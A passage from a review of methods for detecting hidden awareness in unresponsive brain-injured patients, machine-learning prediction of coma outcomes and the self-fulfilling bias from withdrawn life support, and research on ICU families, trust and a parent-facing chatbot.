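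The researchers tested 41 unresponsive patients a few days after they entered hospital with acute brain injuries. After a short training period, 13 of them (32%) could control the beeps. They included all eight patients in whom a separate test had detected hidden awareness. If the two tests had been unrelated, the chance of this overlap would have been less than one in 10,000, so they were almost certainly detecting something in common.

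The other five are harder to interpret. Feedback may have helped them learn the task or stay attentive, in which case the separate test missed them. They could also be false positives. If we assume a false positive rate of 5%, one or two of the 33 patients who had not passed the separate test would appear to control the beeps by chance.

Four of the 13 patients who controlled the beeps regained consciousness before leaving hospital (31%), compared with one of the 28 who did not (4%). The probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is about 3%, by a standard test for small samples. One more recovery among the 28 would have raised it to about 7%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Doctors may also have treated the two groups differently, so the difference does not show that controlling the beeps would predict recovery in other hospitals.

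Doctors judged that nine of the 13 had not regained consciousness by the time they left hospital or died there. If controlling the beeps requires awareness, some of these patients may have been aware but unable to show it. "Regained consciousness" would then mean that signs of awareness had become visible at the bedside.

Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) presents the system as a first step towards communication. The researchers hope patients will eventually be able to report pain or hunger. Lenz (2026) notes in *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken* that the study was small, took place at one hospital and did not allow real conversation. Speeding up a beep on request is much easier than answering a question, because the patient does not have to choose between answers.

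### Testing the same patient repeatedly

Awareness can come and go over hours, so a single session may miss it. Du Bois and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bath tested patients over several sessions with a wearable EEG headset in *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*. Of the 44 people in the study, 14 had unresponsive wakefulness and 17 were in the minimally conscious state. Most of the others had locked-in syndrome, in which a person is fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, and two were healthy volunteers.

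The participants imagined movements such as lifting a weight with the left hand or moving both feet. Sessions progressed from repeated training to real-time feedback and then to more complex mental tasks, including structured questions. According to La Opinión de Málaga's *Una nueva tecnología detecta consciencia oculta en pacientes que no responden*, 73.8% of the patients could reliably change their brain activity. Adding the EEG results to standard behavioural tests raised detection of the minimally conscious state from 39% to 69%.

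The 73.8% (31 of 42 patients) is not an estimate of how common hidden awareness is, because it includes people with locked-in syndrome. If all 11 of those patients succeeded, then 20 of the other 31 did (65%). The 65% is not directly comparable with the 25% in the six-centre study either, because many of the minimally conscious patients may already have followed commands at the bedside.

Repeating the test makes a negative result somewhat more convincing. Suppose each of the 1,000 patients in the example takes the test twice and needs to pass only once. If the two results were independent, sensitivity would rise from 38% to about 62%, and 22% of those who failed both times would still be able to follow commands, compared with 30% of those who failed a single test. But a patient who is deaf or cannot understand speech will fail every time, so the real improvement would be smaller.

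Specificity would also fall, from 95% to about 90%. After six tests it would be about 74%, so about a quarter of patients who cannot follow commands would have passed at least once. Researchers who test repeatedly therefore need a stricter rule than a single pass. The Bath team checked whether patients' signals became more consistent from one session to the next, which is less likely to happen by chance than a single pass.

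### Looking for tiny facial movements

Some patients who seem unresponsive make movements too small for an examiner to notice. Computer vision, software that analyses images, can measure these movements. A camera films the patient's face while a recording plays commands such as "open your eyes" or "stick out your tongue". The software tracks small points on the skin and compares how they move before and after a command.

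In 2025, a team at Stony Brook University in New York State described a system of this kind called SeeMe. In a study of 37 comatose patients, it detected eye opening about four days earlier than clinicians did. Early detection could matter when doctors and relatives are already discussing whether to continue treatment.

It is hard to tell a deliberate movement from a reflex. A loud voice can make someone open their eyes even if they haven't understood the words. Researchers can check whether the movement fits the command. A patient who understands should move the eyes when asked to open them and the mouth when asked to stick out the tongue. But breathing tubes and tape can hide the mouth, and facial paralysis can prevent even small movements.

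The facial test detects faint muscle movements, so it would miss patients whose muscles do not move at all. EEG and MRI can find a response in those patients. However, a doctor who doubts the facial test's result can replay the video and look for the movement, while an EEG classifier provides only a pattern of numbers to look at.

### Disputes over false positives

Early EEG studies showed how the analysis can go wrong. In 2011, Cruse and colleagues reported that 3 of 16 patients in a vegetative state had followed commands on EEG. Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the recordings in 2013 and argued that the evidence was unreliable because the original analysis had treated related stretches of EEG as independent. Cruse and colleagues defended their findings.

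The objection matters for any classifier. Segments recorded within a few seconds of each other look alike whatever the patient is doing, because drowsiness, muscle tension and the contact between electrode and skin all change slowly. If a classifier trains on some segments from one "move" period and then labels others from the same period, it can label them correctly from this resemblance alone. Shuffling the labels segment by segment breaks up the periods, so the check against chance will not reveal the error. Researchers can avoid it by keeping each period whole when they divide the recording for training and testing and when they shuffle the labels.

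Columbia University Irving Medical Center also warned in its account of the 2019 study that a poorly designed test or a faulty analysis could make artefacts look like brain activation. For example, a patient's scalp muscles might tighten briefly whenever the voice speaks. The classifier could learn from that signal unless the researchers remove it or leave out the seconds around each command.

Bodien and colleagues consider false positives unlikely because a patient must keep up the task for minutes. The centres also automated their analyses and tried them on healthy people first. But testing healthy people who follow instructions only measures how often the test detects someone who is doing the task. To measure specificity, researchers need recordings from people who are not doing it, such as volunteers who agree to ignore the commands.

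A rough calculation suggests that chance alone cannot explain the six-centre result. Suppose that none of the 241 unresponsive patients could follow commands and that each method had a false positive rate of 5%. About 8 of the 162 patients who had one test would pass by chance, as would about 8 of the 79 who had both. The total of about 16 is far fewer than the 60 patients who passed. However, some patients did several tasks with the same method, which gave them more chances to pass, and a flawed analysis could have a false positive rate well above 5%.

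Choosing the threshold for these tests is partly an ethical decision because the two kinds of error have different consequences. A false positive may give a family unfounded hope and prolong treatment the patient would not have wanted, while a false negative may remove a reason to continue treatment the patient would have wanted.

### Whether following a command proves experience

Even a correct positive result shows only that the patient's brain activity followed the command. It doesn't show whether the patient experiences anything, and the terms researchers use for the condition differ in how strongly they imply experience. Schnakers and colleagues cite a review that found 25 such terms. They surveyed 96 experts in two rounds, and 75 completed both. By the end, 87% supported "covert awareness" and 73% supported "cognitive motor dissociation", just short of the 75% needed for consensus.

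The experts also agreed on a definition that covers patients with a disorder of consciousness who cannot communicate by speech or gesture but may be able to follow commands or communicate by changing their brain activity. The definition describes an ability, but the name "awareness" also implies experience. A proposed definition of cognitive motor dissociation that referred to hidden "consciousness" received only 63% support. The vote was about terminology and provides no new evidence about what patients feel. Only 28% of the experts reported using tests in which the patient has to perform a task.

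A sceptic can point out that the brain processes much speech automatically. *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 paper on experience and suffering in these patients, cites MRI research from 2005 in which minimally conscious patients only listened to speech, and their language areas responded much like those of healthy people. A patient's brain might likewise respond to the word "hand" without the patient intending to move the hand.

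The command test is harder to explain in this way. The patient has to keep up the activity for 15 to 30 seconds after the voice has stopped, end it on request and repeat this many times. The Harvard Gazette reports that the researchers concluded such patients understand language, remember instructions and can sustain attention. Doctors already accept a repeated hand squeeze on request as evidence of awareness, and anyone who agrees with them but rejects an equally reliable brain response needs to explain why muscle movement makes a difference.

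That argument makes it probable that patients who pass have experiences, but does not prove it, because no test measures experience directly. It also does not apply to patients who fail. Someone who can no longer understand language might still feel pain or recognise a familiar voice, but could not pass a test that depends on spoken instructions.

A positive result also does not show what the patient understands about their situation. Answers to questions would reveal more. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* describes a patient in an MRI scanner who correctly answered five of six questions about his own life by imagining tennis for "yes" and moving around his house for "no". That may be reliable enough to find out whether a patient is in pain, since staff can ask again and watch the effect of a painkiller. A decision to stop life support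 would require much more certainty that the answers are accurate and that the patient understands what the choice means.

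## Models that predict recovery from coma

Patients who pass a test for hidden awareness recover more often than those who fail, but decisions about life support depend on a broader forecast of whether the person will wake up and how disabled they will be. Doctors' most detailed method for making this forecast is for patients who have had a cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops and the brain goes without oxygen. Many prediction models also focus on these patients.

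### How doctors make the forecast

Benghanem, Pruvost-Robieux and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, estimate that about 80% of resuscitated patients are comatose when they reach intensive care. Nearly half of the survivors are still unconscious after 72 hours. Researchers usually call an outcome good if the patient has at most a moderate disability some months later, and poor if the patient is severely disabled, still unconscious or dead. This division is partly a value judgement, because people differ in how much disability they would accept.

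The 2025 European guideline starts with how the patient moves in response to pain. If the response is weak or absent, doctors look for at least two of six further signs:

- pupils that do not react to light, in a patient who also does not blink when something touches the eye
- jerking of the whole body that continues for more than 30 minutes
- an EEG that is nearly flat, or flat with occasional bursts
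- no response in the brain's cortex to electrical pulses at either wrist
- a high blood level of neuron-specific enolase (NSE), a protein that damaged nerve cells release
- widespread damage on a CT or MRI scan

A sign of a poor outcome is safe to use only if it rarely appears in patients who go on to recover. The false positive rate is the share of recovering patients who show the sign. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* measured this rate for the previous version of the guideline. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, measured it in 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All were still comatose three days after the arrest, and their doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good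 outcome.

| Sign | Validation of the 2020 guideline | German patients, first week | German patients, by two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pupil or blink reflex | 0 of 71 (0–5%) | 5 of 29 (6–36%) | 1 of 33 (0–16%) |
| Flat or burst EEG | 0 of 43 (0–8%) | 2 of 19 (1–33%) | 0 of 20 (0–17%) |
| No cortical response | 0 of 18 (0–19%) | 0 of 16 (0–21%) | 0 of 20 (0–17%) |
| High NSE | 3 of 56 (1–15%) | 0 of 32 (0–11%) | 0 of 33 (0–11%) |

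The brackets give 95% confidence intervals for the false positive rate. The German study also set a higher limit for NSE (90 micrograms per litre instead of 60), which lowers this rate but misses more patients with a poor outcome. Even where a sign produced no false positives, the groups were so small that the true rate could be as high as 5% to 21%. Requiring two signs makes a false positive less likely. In the German study, one patient with two bad signs in the first week recovered, but nobody who still had two by the second week did. The two-sign rule identified fewer than a quarter of the German patients who had a poor outcome, partly because the study excluded patients whose doctors withdrew life support early, and those patients tended to have the worst test results.

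Guidelines advise waiting at least 72 hours before drawing a conclusion about recovery. Sedatives can suppress reflexes and delay waking. The EEG can be flat just after the heart restarts, even in patients who soon wake up. An MRI on the first day can look normal despite severe brain damage. Most patients who do well also wake within three or four days, so after the wait many of them no longer need a prediction.

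Clinicians need to wait before drawing a conclusion, but not before running tests. In one large study that Benghanem and colleagues cite, 47% of patients with a poor outcome had a flat or burst EEG at 12 hours, but only 22% did at 36 hours, because the pattern fades. Not everyone who will wake does so by 72 hours, and some patients take 12 to 25 days.

Doctors have less evidence for predicting recovery after other brain injuries. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus* (Madzar, Rajajee and colleagues, 2026) assessed nine clinical features and two prediction models for patients with prolonged seizures. It found that none predicted death reliably enough for doctors to use when advising relatives.

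### From a recording to a probability

A machine learning model learns from past patients whose outcomes are known. The review *Can artificial intelligence improve the diagnosis and prognosis of disorders of consciousness?* describes a neural network that uses five minutes of EEG recorded 12 or 24 hours after cardiac arrest. Software removes noise and cuts the recording into 30 fragments. The network slides small filters along each fragment, and each filter responds to a particular shape in the signal. Later layers combine these responses into a probability of a good outcome, between 0 and 1. The patient's forecast is the average of the 30 probabilities.

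During training, a penalty measures how wrong each forecast was:

penalty = −ln(probability the network gave to what actually happened)

If the network gives a patient a 90% chance of recovery and the patient recovers, the penalty is 0.11. If it gives the same patient a 10% chance, the penalty is 2.30. The software repeatedly adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the average penalty. The outcomes used to calculate the penalty come from hospital records, so if the records misrepresent a patient's prospects, that error passes into the model.

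Models that use clinical data can be simpler. Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results into a score and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−score), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means 88%. Bogdan, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness*, used this method with blood gases and other routine tests from 108 patients to predict death in intensive care, which is different from predicting recovery of the brain. The AUROC rose from 0.82 with admission data to 0.90 with data up to 72 hours. The researchers call the model exploratory and tested it only on patients from the same hospital.

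When the level of breathing support, which staff choose, was added to the model, its predictions depended mostly on that item. They then partly reflected staff's judgement, as the first Epic sepsis model's predictions did.

Developers then have to choose the probability above which a model predicts a poor outcome. At 12 hours, the EEG network in the review identified 58% of the patients who went on to have a poor outcome, with no false positives. The same threshold may produce false positives in other patients. *DeepCRI real time EEG based prognostication after cardiac arrest* describes a more cautious system that updates its forecast over the first 36 hours. It leaves patients in a grey zone unclassified, and it fixes a classification only after the evidence has strongly favoured the same outcome for some time.

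Testing can also go wrong through data leakage, in which information about the test patients' outcomes gets into the training. Some models use one network to summarize each stretch of EEG and a second to make the prediction. If the first network has trained on a test patient's outcome, its summary may contain information about that outcome. *Preventing Data Leakage in EEG-Based Survival Prediction* (2026) identifies an overlooked leak in multi-stage models.

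### Results on patients from elsewhere

One of the strongest recent results comes from an MRI model. *Deep white matter MRI predicts outcomes in coma of various etiologies* (Puybasset, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) used scans of the deep white matter, the fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. The model had an AUROC of 0.89 on an external group of patients. It identified 68.6% of patients with a poor outcome, with a false positive rate of 1.9%, and made no prediction for 30.8% of patients.

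The reported percentages are consistent with one false positive among 52 patients who recovered, or two among 104. By the standard formula, the upper limit of the confidence interval would then be about 10% or 7%, respectively. If 300 of 1,000 comatose patients would recover with treatment, a false positive rate of 1.9% would mean that about 6 of them were wrongly predicted to have a poor outcome. At a rate of 10%, the number would be 30.

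Researchers built DeepCRI using data from 522 patients and tested it on 167 from elsewhere. If 80 of those 167 recovered, and the system wrongly predicted no recovery for none of them, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate would still extend to 4.5%. To bring the upper limit below 1%, researchers would need about 370 recovering patients and no false positives.

Less evidence exists on whether models do better than doctors. Physics World's *AI predicts coma outcome from EEG trace* reports that an earlier Dutch algorithm matched trained specialists. That would help a hospital without such specialists, but a doctor who follows the guideline combines the EEG with reflexes, scans and blood tests. A model is most useful if it adds information about patients whose outcome is still uncertain after these tests. Xhepa, Degano and colleagues (2026) studied such patients in *EEG-based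 machine-learning prognostication in comatose patients with indeterminate outcome after cardiac arrest*.

### How a wrong prediction comes true

All these accuracy figures come from comparing a forecast with what happened to the patient. The comparison is not fair if the forecast can lead doctors to withdraw life support, because the forecast can then affect the outcome.

Suppose a model marks 100 patients as hopeless, although 20 of them would recover with treatment. Doctors withdraw support from 90 of the 100, in effect at random, and those 90 die. The expected numbers are:

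| | Would recover with treatment | Would not recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support withdrawn | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Support continued | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Only 2 patients recover. The model was right about 80 patients, but the records make it look right about 98. In general,

recorded recovery rate = true recovery rate × share of patients whose treatment continued

which here is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. The 18 patients who could have recovered look exactly like the 72 who could not, and each of their deaths seems to confirm the forecast.

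The recorded false positive rate also falls. If another 180 patients, whom the model did not mark, also recover, the true rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%, but the recorded rate is 2 out of 182, or about 1%.

If developers train a second model on these records, it will predict a 2% chance of recovery for such patients. Doctors who continued treatment for 10 patients in 100 under the first forecast might continue it for only 1 in 100 under the second. The expected number of recoveries would then fall to 0.2 in 100, and a third model would predict a 0.2% chance. Yet 20 in 100 could still recover if all were treated.

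Doctors' own forecasts can start this process without AI. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, examined the records of 2,676 patients at an American hospital who had been resuscitated from cardiac arrest. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 of them (62%), so nobody can know whether those patients would have recovered. Medical researchers commonly count all such patients as unable to recover. A model trained this way learns which patients doctors gave up on as well as which were beyond help.

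### Early withdrawal and unexpected recovery

Doctors often withdraw life support within 72 hours of a cardiac arrest. Lagebrant's *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest* analysed 1,829 patients from a large trial of temperature treatment. About half had a formal assessment of their prognosis, and doctors withdrew support from 36% of patients in each group. The median time of withdrawal was 141 hours after the arrest for patients with an assessment and 53 hours for those without. The groups are not directly comparable, because a patient who died or woke early could not have a late assessment. Brain injury was also a less common reason for withdrawal among patients without an assessment, so doctors probably made some of the early decisions because other organs were failing.

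Ankerstjerne, Fenger and colleagues (2026) found in *Treatment-Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care* that doctors in a Copenhagen unit for patients with brain and spinal injuries withdrew support from 124 of 694 patients. Half of these decisions came within 36 hours of arrival. Within 30 days, 121 of the 124 had died, compared with 8% of those who had full treatment. The 124 were more severely ill from the start, so the comparison does not show how many would have lived with continued support. Ankerstjerne and colleagues acknowledge that a poor prognosis after withdrawal is self-fulfilling.

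Decisions to withdraw life-sustaining treatment vary with patients' age and race as well as the severity of their injuries. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (Abboud, Jutras and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 studies of severe brain injury. Each extra year of age typically raised the odds of withdrawal by 2% to 6%. At 4% a year, the odds double in about 18 years. In one study, age predicted early withdrawal more strongly than injury severity did. Most of the studies that examined race found that doctors withdrew support more often from White patients. In a large study of bleeding around the brain, the odds of withdrawal were 30% lower for Black patients and 60% lower for Hispanic patients than for White patients. Families' wishes may explain some of these differences.

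Older brains may recover less well, and doctors stop treating older patients sooner. A model that uses age will therefore learn both effects, and it cannot separate them if the records count each withdrawal of treatment as a failure to recover.

In the German study, some patients recovered against expectation. Of the 29 recovering patients who had the reflex test in the first week, five had no pupil or blink reflex at their last test that week. In all, 24 patients had that result, so a doctor who relied on it alone to predict a poor outcome would have been wrong about a fifth of them. The patient who recovered despite two bad signs had missing reflexes and a flat or burst EEG, but both signs were gone a week later.

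### Testing the remedies

The most convincing check is to test predictions where doctors rarely withdraw life support. Goetze and colleagues cite a Korean registry and an Italian study from such settings. In both, no patient with any recommended pair of guideline signs recovered. This is good evidence that the signs detect brain damage and do not merely predict doctors' decisions. It does not show the same for software, which may use other patterns in the data.

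Developers could train and test their models on such patients. *The Prediction of Early Neurological Outcomes in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Patients* describes a model built on 1,372 patients from the Korean registry and tested further on 314 patients at another hospital. The researchers left out patients with a do-not-resuscitate order, so even these records exclude some patients whose treatment doctors limited.

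Excluding patients whose treatment was withdrawn is a weaker remedy. In the example with 100 marked patients, it leaves the 10 who continued treatment. Eight of them did not recover, which correctly shows that the model is right about 80% of marked patients. But the false positive rate is still understated at 2 out of 182, because both numbers omit the 18 patients who could have recovered had their treatment continued. The German figures have the same weakness.

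Goetze and colleagues tried to address this by examining 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn support early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly with continued treatment. Their median NSE level was 82, compared with 30 in patients with a poor outcome and 20 in those who recovered. This gives some reassurance that doctors were not withdrawing support from patients who looked likely to recover. However, the doctors had seen the results and could act on them, so this group would have had bad results whether or not the tests reliably predicted recovery.

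Puybasset and colleagues also recalculated their results without patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support. The false positive rate for a poor outcome rose from 1.9% to 3.4%. This rate is calculated only among patients who recover, so it should not have changed if all the excluded patients had died. The two figures may therefore come from different groups. Among patients who did badly, the share for whom the model had predicted a good outcome rose from 5% to about 18%. Including patients who died after withdrawal had helped make the model look better at avoiding false hope.

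Delaying the decision gives patients time to prove a forecast wrong. When Goetze and colleagues used each patient's first test in the two weeks instead of the last, the false positive rate rose from 3% to 18% for reflexes and from 0% to 10% for the EEG. Repeated behavioural examinations also improved the forecast, but only in the second week. Waiting has a drawback, since 25 of the 58 German patients who were alive after a year were severely disabled, and some may not have wanted to survive in that state.

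Some researchers are trying to predict outcomes sooner. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* describes an international study of forecasts at 24 hours, using EEG, scans, a blood test and the patient's movements. Families may find it harder to wait after an early forecast, even though it does not have to lead to an early decision.

Blinding means hiding a prediction from the doctors who decide on treatment. A hospital can easily do this with software by running it without showing them the output. But doctors who read the same EEG may reach the same conclusion and withdraw life support from the same patients, so the test is fully blind only if they cannot see the recording either. That is hard to justify when the recording is part of ordinary care. Blinding also ends once the hospital starts using the model, and from then on the hospital's records will make the model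 look more accurate than it is.

Researchers can also try to correct the records statistically. One method, inverse probability weighting, uses each patient whose treatment continued to represent similar patients whose treatment stopped. In the example, treatment continued for 1 in 10 patients, so each of them counts ten times, and the 2 recoveries become 20, the correct number.

The method works only if nothing outside the records influenced both the decision and the patient's chances. Suppose doctors noticed faint signs of waking that nobody wrote down, and so continued treatment for 5 of the 20 patients who could recover and for 5 of the others. The correction would count the 5 recoveries as 50 and predict a 50% chance instead of 20%. The method also fails if doctors withdraw support from every patient of a certain kind, because no similar patients remain on treatment whose outcomes could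 be used to estimate theirs.

Schoeffer and colleagues compared ten ways of handling the 1,650 unknown outcomes. Some used only the records. Others used the judgements of 38 specialists, who had reviewed many of the cases and estimated each patient's chance of waking with continued treatment. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as a threshold for withdrawal, so the researchers counted how many of these patients each model put at or below it:

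| How the model treated patients after withdrawal | What it assumes | Share with a predicted chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them all as unable to recover | Every withdrawal was right | 52.0% |
| Left them out | They resemble the other patients | 30.1% |
| Left them out and gave more weight to similar patients | The records hold everything that mattered | 31.0% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar treated patient | Similar data mean similar prospects | 23.4% |
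| Used all three specialists' estimates for each patient | Each estimate deserves equal weight | 6.7% |
| Used the most hopeful specialist's estimate | The optimist is right | 0.6% |

All ten models performed almost identically on patients with known outcomes, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.93, so an ordinary accuracy test could not show which to use. But for 323 of the patients with unknown outcomes, about one in five, at least one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another put it above 10%.

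Part of the gap comes from how the researchers converted the specialists' ratings. They used the top of each range, so a "very small chance" of 1% to 5% became 5%, which raised those models' estimates of the chance of recovery. But the models that used only the records also gave widely different predictions, and further analysis of the same records cannot show which is right.

### The case for and against using the models

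The best argument for these models is that doctors' decisions vary for reasons unrelated to the patient's brain. Two doctors may read the same EEG differently, or may differ on the patient age at which they become pessimistic. Software gives the same output for the same data at any hour. It could also help hospitals that lack specialists. HospiMedica's *AI Model Accurately Predicts Neurological Recovery After Cardiac Arrest* (2026) describes how researchers in Singapore adapted a model for places with little data of their own.

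False hope also does harm, because it can commit a patient to months of treatment they would have refused. Benghanem and colleagues estimate that the guideline may still leave 20% to 30% of patients without a clear forecast, even when doctors also look for signs of a good outcome. Software could reduce that share by classifying some of these patients correctly. The MRI model left a similar share of its own patients unclassified, so its results do not show that it would reduce the number of unclear cases.

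However, consistent forecasts do not help if they are wrong. When one doctor is too pessimistic, a colleague may disagree and the patient may get more time. An overly pessimistic model would repeat its error in every hospital that used it, and a doctor who had seen its output could not give an independent second opinion. A model trained on records in which doctors gave up sooner on older people would reproduce that pattern while appearing objective.

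Better prediction may also have little effect on care. *Changes in diagnostic and care trajectories following use of continuous EEG monitoring* compared patients before and after a switch to continuous EEG. Continuous EEG identified an additional 12.2% of patients with a poor prognosis and correctly predicted a third of the good outcomes, but the course of care and its costs did not change.

The evidence supports predictions of recovery more readily than predictions of no recovery. If a model predicts recovery and doctors continue treatment, the hospital can see whether the patient wakes and count the model's errors, but nobody can find out whether a prediction of no recovery was wrong once doctors have withdrawn life support. A model could therefore reasonably prompt doctors to keep treating a patient they were about to give up on. A prediction of no recovery should not count as one of the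 two signs that the guideline requires until researchers have tested the model on many patients whose treatment continued.

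## Studies of families and AI in intensive care

A forecast of recovery influences a surrogate only if they hear about it, understand it and believe it. Surrogates and doctors often disagree about a patient's prospects even when no AI is involved, and the reasons they disagree indicate how much difference software designed for families could make.

### Why relatives and doctors disagree

In *Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis*, White, Ernecoff and colleagues (2016) surveyed 229 surrogates of 174 patients in four San Francisco ICUs. On the patient's fifth day on a ventilator, the doctor estimated the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay. Within an hour, the surrogate answered the same question without knowing the doctor's answer, and then guessed what the doctor thought. The doctor's and surrogate's own estimates differed by at least 20 percentage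 points in 122 cases (53%). The surrogate was more hopeful than the doctor in 98 of these cases and less hopeful in 24.

Researchers can use the surrogate's guess of the doctor's estimate to separate two causes of disagreement. Suppose the doctor puts survival at 30%, the surrogate thinks the doctor would say 50%, and the surrogate's own estimate is 70%. The 20 points between 30% and 50% are a misunderstanding, and the 20 points between 50% and 70% are a difference in belief. Of the 122 surrogates who disagreed with the doctor, 65 had both a misunderstanding and a different belief, 38 had only a misunderstanding, and 7 had only a different belief. Data were missing for the other 12.

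These counts probably exaggerate both causes, because White and colleagues included gaps as small as one point. Poor reading skills do not explain the misunderstandings, since the surrogates' median score on a health literacy test was 35 out of 36. But a fifth of surrogates reported no conversation about the patient's prospects, so some may have been guessing at an opinion nobody had told them.

The researchers also interviewed 71 surrogates who were more hopeful than the doctor. Of these, 34 felt that staying hopeful would help the patient or protect the surrogates themselves, 24 believed the patient had strengths the doctor did not know about, and 19 gave religious reasons. A clearer explanation of the medical facts might not change any of these views.

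The doctors' estimates were more accurate than the surrogates' (AUROC 0.83 against 0.74). However, 66 of the 75 deaths followed doctors' withdrawal of life support, so some of the doctors' apparent accuracy may come from self-fulfilling predictions, although surrogates also had a say in those decisions.

*A Multicenter Study of the Causes and Consequences of Optimistic Expectations* (White, Carson and colleagues, 2019) later found the same two causes of surrogates' optimism. It also found that this optimism was associated with longer life support before death, which may be a harm if the patient would not have wanted the extra treatment.

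Disagreement is at least as common after brain injury. In *Assessment of Discordance Between Physicians and Family Members Regarding Prognosis*, Kiker, Rutz Voumard and colleagues (2021) asked doctors and relatives to estimate the chance that a patient would be independent six months later. The two estimates differed by at least 20 percentage points for 118 of 193 patients (61%). On average, doctors gave a 33% chance, relatives thought the doctor would say 42%, and relatives themselves gave 54%. A perfect explanation would remove the 9-point misunderstanding of the doctor's estimate, but relatives might still be 12 points more optimistic than the doctor.

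Doctors in this study had trouble telling whether a family had misunderstood them or disagreed with them. When a nurse rated a family's understanding as fair or worse, the family was more likely to have misunderstood the doctor. A low rating from the doctor had no clear link with misunderstanding, but it was linked with families being more hopeful than they thought the doctor was. Doctors may therefore respond to a family's disagreement by explaining the facts again, and a hospital could make the same mistake by giving such a family an AI summary.

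Relatives can also disagree with a doctor's forecast while trusting the medical information they receive. Kiker and colleagues asked relatives how much they trusted this information, and 121 of the 193 gave the highest score, 10 out of 10. Since 118 relatives disagreed with the doctor, at least 46 must have trusted the information completely and still made a very different forecast.

### Trust in the doctor and in the health system

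*Surrogate Trust in the Intensive Care Unit* (Kazi, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compared surrogates' trust in ICU doctors with their trust in the health system. Of the 83 surrogates approached at a Philadelphia hospital, 27 took part. Their trust in doctors averaged 42.4 on a scale from 10 to 50, and their distrust of the health system averaged 19.3 on a scale from 9 to 45.

When both results are converted to a scale from 0 to 100, surrogates' trust is about 81 for doctors and about 71 for the health system. The researchers conclude that surrogates trust doctors more, but the evidence is weak because the two questionnaires contain different questions and the paper does not report a statistical test of the difference. People who trust hospitals may also have been more willing to join a study about trust.

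The answers to individual questions are more relevant to AI. Surrogates rated doctors slightly higher on competence than on values such as honesty and compassion, and lowest on admitting mistakes (3.8 out of 5). Of the criticisms of the health system, they came closest to agreeing that it puts money before patients, but on average they slightly disagreed. A relative who sees an AI system as the doctor's instrument may trust it more than one who thinks the hospital bought it to save money. The study had no questions about AI, so it did not test this.

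### Relying on software through the clinician

Early warning systems send their alerts to staff, so relatives seldom see them. A relative may therefore rely on software without knowing it exists, because the doctor has already taken its output into account. In this invented example, a doctor sees a model's forecast and then talks to a patient's daughter:

| Estimate | Chance of recovery | Reason for the change from the row above |
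|---|---|---|
| The software's | 10% | |
| The doctor's, after seeing the software's | 20% | The doctor's own judgement |
| What the daughter thinks the doctor believes | 35% | Misunderstanding |
| The daughter's own | 50% | Different belief |

To measure the daughter's reliance on the software, researchers would need to know how much her estimate would change if the software gave a different figure. Suppose it gave 30% instead of 10%. If the doctor's estimate moved half as far as the software's, and the daughter's half as far as the doctor's, hers would rise by 5 percentage points. Her reliance on the software, which she had never seen, would be 5/20, or a quarter.

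Asking her whether she trusts AI would not reveal any of this, because she might answer based on a chatbot she uses at home or on how much she likes the doctor. Researchers could learn more by describing an invented patient to relatives, telling half that the forecast came from a doctor and half that software had contributed to it. If they also varied the forecast, they could see whether relatives gave it less weight when they knew about the software.

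### A chatbot that can answer from the child's records

Software made for families gives them information directly instead of through a clinician. Hunter, Thammasitboon and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of a Large Language Model Chatbot to Support Parental Understanding*, tested a chatbot with 14 parents of children in a Houston ICU. For each parent, the lead investigator gave the chatbot the child's latest progress notes, test results and medication list. The parent then typed questions for ten minutes without supervision. Afterwards, the investigator reviewed the conversation with the parent to correct any errors.

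Parents asked a median of six questions, most often about treatment. About one question in six concerned the child's prospects. The platform automatically deleted data, but parents approved of 44 of the 46 answers for which ratings remained. None said they would go back to using only their previous sources of information.

The lead investigator and the clinician treating the child separately rated the accuracy of every sentence the chatbot wrote, and a third doctor settled their disagreements. Eight of the 1,225 sentences (0.7%) contained errors, all of which the reviewers considered minor. Some concerned the reason for giving a drug.

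Each parent read about 88 sentences in ten minutes, so an error rate of 0.7% means four errors for every seven conversations, or about four a week for a parent who used the chatbot for ten minutes a day. No conversation contained a serious error, but with only 14 conversations, the true share with one could be as high as 23%. Checking each sentence also does not reveal important facts that the chatbot left out.

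It is less clear whether the parents understood their child's condition better. They rated the improvement at 5 out of 6, but people are poor judges of their own understanding. In *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication*, 88% of 325 surrogates rated their understanding as good or excellent, while 76% of 351 doctors rated surrogates' understanding as fair or worse. The doctors could be wrong too, since doctors in the brain injury study seem to have mistaken disagreement for misunderstanding. A better test would be to ask parents what the doctor thinks, before and after they use the chatbot, and compare their answers with the doctor's actual view.

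The researchers plan a randomised trial with about 135 parents. Its main outcome will be how likely parents are to recommend the chatbot. This measures satisfaction, and a parent could recommend a chatbot that had misled them. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that a trial would be more informative if it also measured parents' knowledge and anxiety and observed their conversations with staff.

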